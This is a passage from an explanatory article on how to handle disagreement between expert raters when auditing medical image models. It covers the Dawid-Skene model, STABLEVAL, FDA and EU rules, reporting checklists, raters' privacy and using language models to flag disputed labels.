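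The more detail she publishes, the more of the figures above her readers can check. If she publishes every rater's label for every image, next to the model's answer, they can reproduce all of them. If she publishes only the number of votes per image, they can reproduce the results under the three aggregation rules but not A's 20 points or B's 6. If she publishes only the final labels, they can't tell that the raters disagreed.

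Agreement statistics are a useful summary if the auditor reports them for each concept, because a pooled figure, such as SkinCon's 92%, can hide a few very unreliable concepts. They also need intervals. In the example, Fleiss' kappa for streaks is 0.62, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.79, so 100 images are too few to tell whether the raters agree moderately or well. But agreement statistics can't replace the repeated audit. If the model had made two or three errors on each rater's eight disputed images, kappa would still be 0.62, but the two gaps would be nearly the same.

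### Discussion among experts

The auditor could ask the raters to resolve their disagreement instead of reporting it. Discussion works well for slips and vague definitions, and it can produce written rules for future raters. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), by He, Zhou and colleagues, gives examples of how long that takes. Literary scholars who wanted to label "acts of God" in novels met weekly for two semesters. Three experts spent three months refining the rules for a collection of Chinese policy documents, each labelling about 500 paragraphs a week and then comparing results.

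Discussion is less suitable for differences in threshold. If A persuades B to accept all her labels, the audit will show a 20-point gap and perfect agreement. The two may have adopted a sensible convention, or B may have deferred to a more senior colleague. Either way, other dermatologists may still use B's original threshold, and a reader who sees only the final labels won't know that.

The remedy is to have the raters label independently and save their labels before they discuss them. In *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers did something similar when they scored 16 guidance documents from 1 to 7. They discussed scores that differed by two points or more, but only to check whether one of them had misunderstood a criterion. They kept their original scores for the analysis and reached a consensus only on each document's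 overall rating and recommendation. An auditor could do the same, record the reason for each changed label, and let the raters leave a label unresolved.

### Estimating each rater's errors with the Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, although some may be more careful than others. The Dawid-Skene model, which dates from 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is from the labels alone. It assumes that each image has one true label that nobody observes, and that each rater has fixed probabilities of reporting it correctly or incorrectly. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, describe the calculation, which for a yes/no concept goes as follows:

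1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how common the concept is, how often each rater finds it when it is present, and how often she reports it when it is absent.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that the concept is present in each image, given the votes.
4. Estimate the rates again, with each image counting as "present" in proportion to its probability.
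5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing, then give each image its more probable label.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. Let m be the share of images with the concept. Then

P(present | votes) = m × P(votes | present) / [m × P(votes | present) + (1 − m) × P(votes | absent)],

where the probability of the votes is the product of the probabilities of each rater's vote. Suppose that m is 0.3 and that the model has arrived at these rates for three raters:

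| Rater | Says "present" when it is present | Says "present" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 90% | 20% |
| B (strict) | 60% | 1% |
| C | 80% | 10% |

If only A says "present", the two terms are

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.022 and 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.125,

so the probability that the concept is present is 0.022/(0.022 + 0.125), or about 15%. If only B says "present", the same calculation gives 42%, because B hardly ever sees the concept where the others don't. A majority vote would treat the two cases alike.

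The auditor in the opening example could not use this model because she has only two raters. Two raters can produce four combinations of yes/no votes. The shares of those combinations add up to 1, so only three are independent, but the model has five unknown rates. Three raters give seven independent shares for seven unknown rates, which is just enough.

Even with more raters, the model can fail because contested labels may not have a single true value. If three dermatologists count faint streaks as streaks and two don't, the model will probably treat the two as missing streaks. Its "error rates" then measure how far each rater is from the dominant reading. The model would also count the experts who put the sales sentence about farm performance in a different category from the majority as wrong, although both categories fitted. Bonagiri and colleagues provide an unintended example. They applied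 this kind of model to ratings in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, and it estimated that the best of 65 raters was 82% accurate. It is unclear what it would mean for someone to be right about their own preference 82% of the time.

The model also assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose two raters, each with C's rates, both say "present". The model counts their votes as independent evidence and gives a 96% probability that the concept is present. If the raters trained together and always make the same mistakes, the second vote adds nothing, and the probability should be 77%. Difficult images cause the same problem, since everyone is more likely to miss a faint streak.

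### STABLEVAL

Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL to compare AI systems whose outputs people have graded. It estimates the raters' error rates much as the standard Dawid-Skene method does, but skips the final rounding. If an answer has a 42% probability of being correct, the system that wrote it gets 0.42 of a point, whereas Dawid-Skene would give it 0. A system's score is the average over all its answers. An auditor could adapt this to concepts by counting an image with a 42% probability of having streaks as 0.42 of an image with streaks.

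The aim is a ranking that doesn't depend much on which raters took part. To test this, the researchers ranked the systems using all the raters, ranked them again using random subsets, and compared the results. They also ran simulations with known true labels so that they could measure the error in each system's score. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000. A value of 5 means that scores are typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

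| Simulation | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per answer | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 5 labels per answer | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| 9 labels per answer | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% of raters adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

With three labels per answer, STABLEVAL has a higher error than majority vote, although Bonagiri and colleagues write that its error is consistently lower. This matters for concept audits, which seldom have more than three raters. Dawid-Skene had the lowest error in every simulation. The researchers accept this and argue that STABLEVAL's strength is stability, but STABLEVAL and Dawid-Skene tie to three decimal places in the simulations for which they report stability. With three labels per answer, both reached a rank correlation of 0.989, compared with 0.985 for majority vote.

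The case for STABLEVAL therefore rests mainly on one set of real ratings, MT-Bench. In it, 65 raters judged 960 answers from six chatbots and were unanimous on only 17% of them. When the researchers varied the raters, a chatbot's rank had an average standard deviation of 0.26 with majority vote, 0.22 with Dawid-Skene and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. Majority vote and STABLEVAL ranked the six chatbots in the same order, although one chatbot's score rose from 0.48 to 0.62.

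In two other datasets, all the methods were perfectly stable, but each dataset had only two systems to rank. In the fourth, two experts graded 39 medical research summaries written by six systems. STABLEVAL was the least stable method on this dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the other two. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and warn that estimates may be unreliable when there are few raters or labels.

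Stability is also a limited goal, because a method that ignored the raters and ranked the systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that stable rankings can still be biased and that a model like theirs could obscure genuine minority views. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the answers, so they don't reflect how the results might change with different raters. An auditor who uses such a model should publish its results alongside those from each rater.

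### Legal duties

Few laws deal directly with disagreement between raters, and the European Union's AI Act comes closest. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 10 will require providers of those systems to manage how they label data, and to use training and test data that are as free of errors as possible for their purpose. It doesn't specify a number of raters, a measure of agreement or a way to settle disputes. "Free of errors" is also hard to apply to a contested label, since there may be no correct version to compare it with. The article doesn't make clear whether a provider should document the dispute or can report only the majority label. Because it addresses providers' own datasets, it may not cover labels that an outside auditor collects.

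In the United States, makers of medical devices must have procedures for validating that a device meets its users' needs and its intended use. The details about raters are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), explicitly nonbinding draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA put the final version on the B-list of lower-priority topics in its agenda for the 2026 fiscal year. According to MedTech Dive, the head of the agency's device centre said that staff were reviewing comments on the draft.

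The draft is still the most detailed official text on the subject. It defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" and asks companies to describe the uncertainty in it. If clinicians supplied the reference standard, FDA wants to know:

- how many there were and what qualifications they had,
- what information they saw and what grading instructions they followed,
- how the company combined their judgments or settled disagreements,
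- how much they varied, between clinicians or within the same clinician, and whether that is normal for the task,
- how the company dealt with unclear or missing results.

For other labels, which would include concepts, the agency recommends that raters work without knowing each other's decisions. It also asks for a plan to correct wrong labels. A company is not legally required to follow these recommendations, but ignoring them could be risky, since the agency can ask for more information before it authorises a device.

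### Reporting guidelines

Researchers' guidelines are also voluntary, although a journal can make them a condition of publication. The main one for medical images is the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024). Five of its 44 items cover the "reference standard", a term it uses instead of "ground truth" because medical labels may be uncertain. Researchers should explain how they obtained the reference standard and why they chose it, who the raters were, what instructions the raters had, and how they labelled the test set. Researchers should also report how they measured and tried to reduce variation between raters and within the same rater, and how they resolved discrepancies. For subjective grades such as "mild" or "severe", CLAIM recommends giving raters an atlas of examples.

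Other study types have their own guidelines, and Ochman and colleagues mention TRIPOD+AI for prediction models and STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy. Where a prediction model's outcomes or inputs depend on subjective judgment, good reporting includes the qualifications and demographics of the people who made those judgments. STARD-AI, the newest of these guidelines (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025), extends STARD, a checklist for studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard. More than 300 journals endorse STARD (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, 2015).

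Of the 16 radiology documents that Ochman and colleagues reviewed, 13 address the reference standard or the labelling. One of them, RIDGE, which covers models that outline structures in images, asks researchers to report how they resolved disagreements. The texts described here ask researchers to report how much raters varied, but neither CLAIM nor the FDA draft's list specifically asks them to show how the model's score changes with the rater. A study could report a kappa of 0.62 and a majority vote, and so satisfy CLAIM's items on raters, without revealing that its main finding is 20 points under one rater's labels and 6 under another's.

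Guidelines also have little effect if researchers don't follow them. In 2021, *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* checked 186 studies of cancer diagnosis against CLAIM's original version. Only 46 defined their reference standard as the checklist asks, and five gave a reason for choosing it. Researchers can also disagree about whether a paper complies. *AID-RT* describes a study in which six researchers scored ten radiotherapy papers using TRIPOD and PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias. They agreed no more than chance would predict.

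### Raters' privacy

Publishing every label can expose the raters. An employer or a patient's lawyer might notice that a dermatologist misses streaks that everyone else sees. Estimated error rates make this worse because they look like a grade. Bonagiri and colleagues list the estimated accuracy, from 80% down to 52%, of all eight raters who labeled a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots. They identify the raters by number instead of name, but that offers limited protection on a small panel. Many dermatology studies list their raters as authors, so details such as years of experience could identify the one with the lowest score. Reporting more about the raters' backgrounds, as the guidelines recommend, makes them easier to identify.

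An auditor can make raters harder to identify by giving each one a new code number for every concept. Readers can still calculate agreement and repeat the audit for each concept, but they can't combine one rater's labels into a profile or see whether the same rater is strict about everything. Publishing only vote counts protects raters better, but readers then can't see individual labels or fit a Dawid-Skene model. If the full labels are too sensitive to publish, the auditor could let another researcher check them in confidence. She should tell the raters which option she has chosen before they start.

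### Reports too hedged to act on

A hospital deciding whether to use a model may not know what to do with an audit that reports results for two raters and three aggregation rules, each with an interval. The hospital might ignore the audit, or a developer might use the raters' disagreement to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

The auditor can avoid much of this by asking beforehand what result would change the decision. Suppose the hospital would restrict the model if its error rate were at least 5 points higher on images with streaks. Both raters' estimates are above that, so their disagreement doesn't affect the recommendation, and the auditor can put the details in an appendix. If the limit were 10 points, the hospital would restrict the model based on A's labels but not B's, so the disagreement would belong in the report's first paragraph.

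In both cases she also has to mention the small sample, since even A's interval starts at 2 points. If the hospital can pay for more work, more images would help with the 5-point limit, because the raters' labels already lead to the same conclusion. With the 10-point limit, it needs more raters as well.

### Sending disputed labels to more experts

Additional experts can label only the cases on which the first experts disagreed. Suppose two experts each label ten concepts in 100 images and disagree on 16% of the 1,000 labels. Three more experts would make 480 decisions if they labeled only the 160 disputed cases, compared with 3,000 if they labeled everything.

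If the new experts see only the disputed labels, they can't catch cases where the first two experts made the same mistake, so the auditor should mix in a random sample of undisputed ones. Adding 40 would bring the total to 600 decisions and keep the new experts from assuming that every case is disputed. The auditor should calculate agreement from the first two experts' labels on all the images, because agreement among all five experts on the disputed images would make the concept look less reliable than it is.

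If even 600 decisions are too many, she can start with the concepts whose disputes affect the findings. A concept with poor agreement may not need more raters if the model's error gap is close to zero whichever rater's labels are used. Streaks need more raters if the hospital's limit is 10 points.

Language models could help to find disputed cases before any expert has labelled them. He and colleagues tested this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months refining a codebook, the written rules for labelling what a tutor says. The researchers went back to its earliest version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 utterances. They measured the models' disagreement on each utterance as

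D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where p is the share of models that chose a given label and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree, 0.25 if they split five to one, 0.39 if they split three to three between two labels, and 1 if each chooses a different label.

Experts then labelled some of the utterances with high disagreement and explained their reasons, and a language model used their labels and explanations to rewrite the codebook. Language models matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9% of the time with the new codebook, compared with 57.8% with the one that had taken six months. When experts instead answered general questions about the disputed cases without seeing them, the best version reached 60.5%.

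This is good evidence that a few hours of expert time are more useful when spent on disputed cases. But the test measured how well language models follow each codebook, and human raters might still do better with the six-month version. The experts also already knew the task, so a new team might need longer. At 64.9% accuracy, about a third of the labels still differ from the experts'. Language models may also miss the cases that divide experts. In HealthBench, software could barely predict which chatbot answers physicians would disagree on. If all six models make the same mistake, D is 0 and no expert sees the case. For a concept audit, having two experts label cases independently is probably a safer way to find disputes, with language models as an additional check.

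In the opening example, having three more dermatologists label the 16 disputed images would take only 48 decisions. If all three side with A every time, the gap is 20 points and four of the five raters support that figure. If they split as the first two did, a sixth opinion is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. The auditor could then report streaks as a contested concept, or ask the raters to label clear and faint streaks separately and check which kind the model gets wrong.
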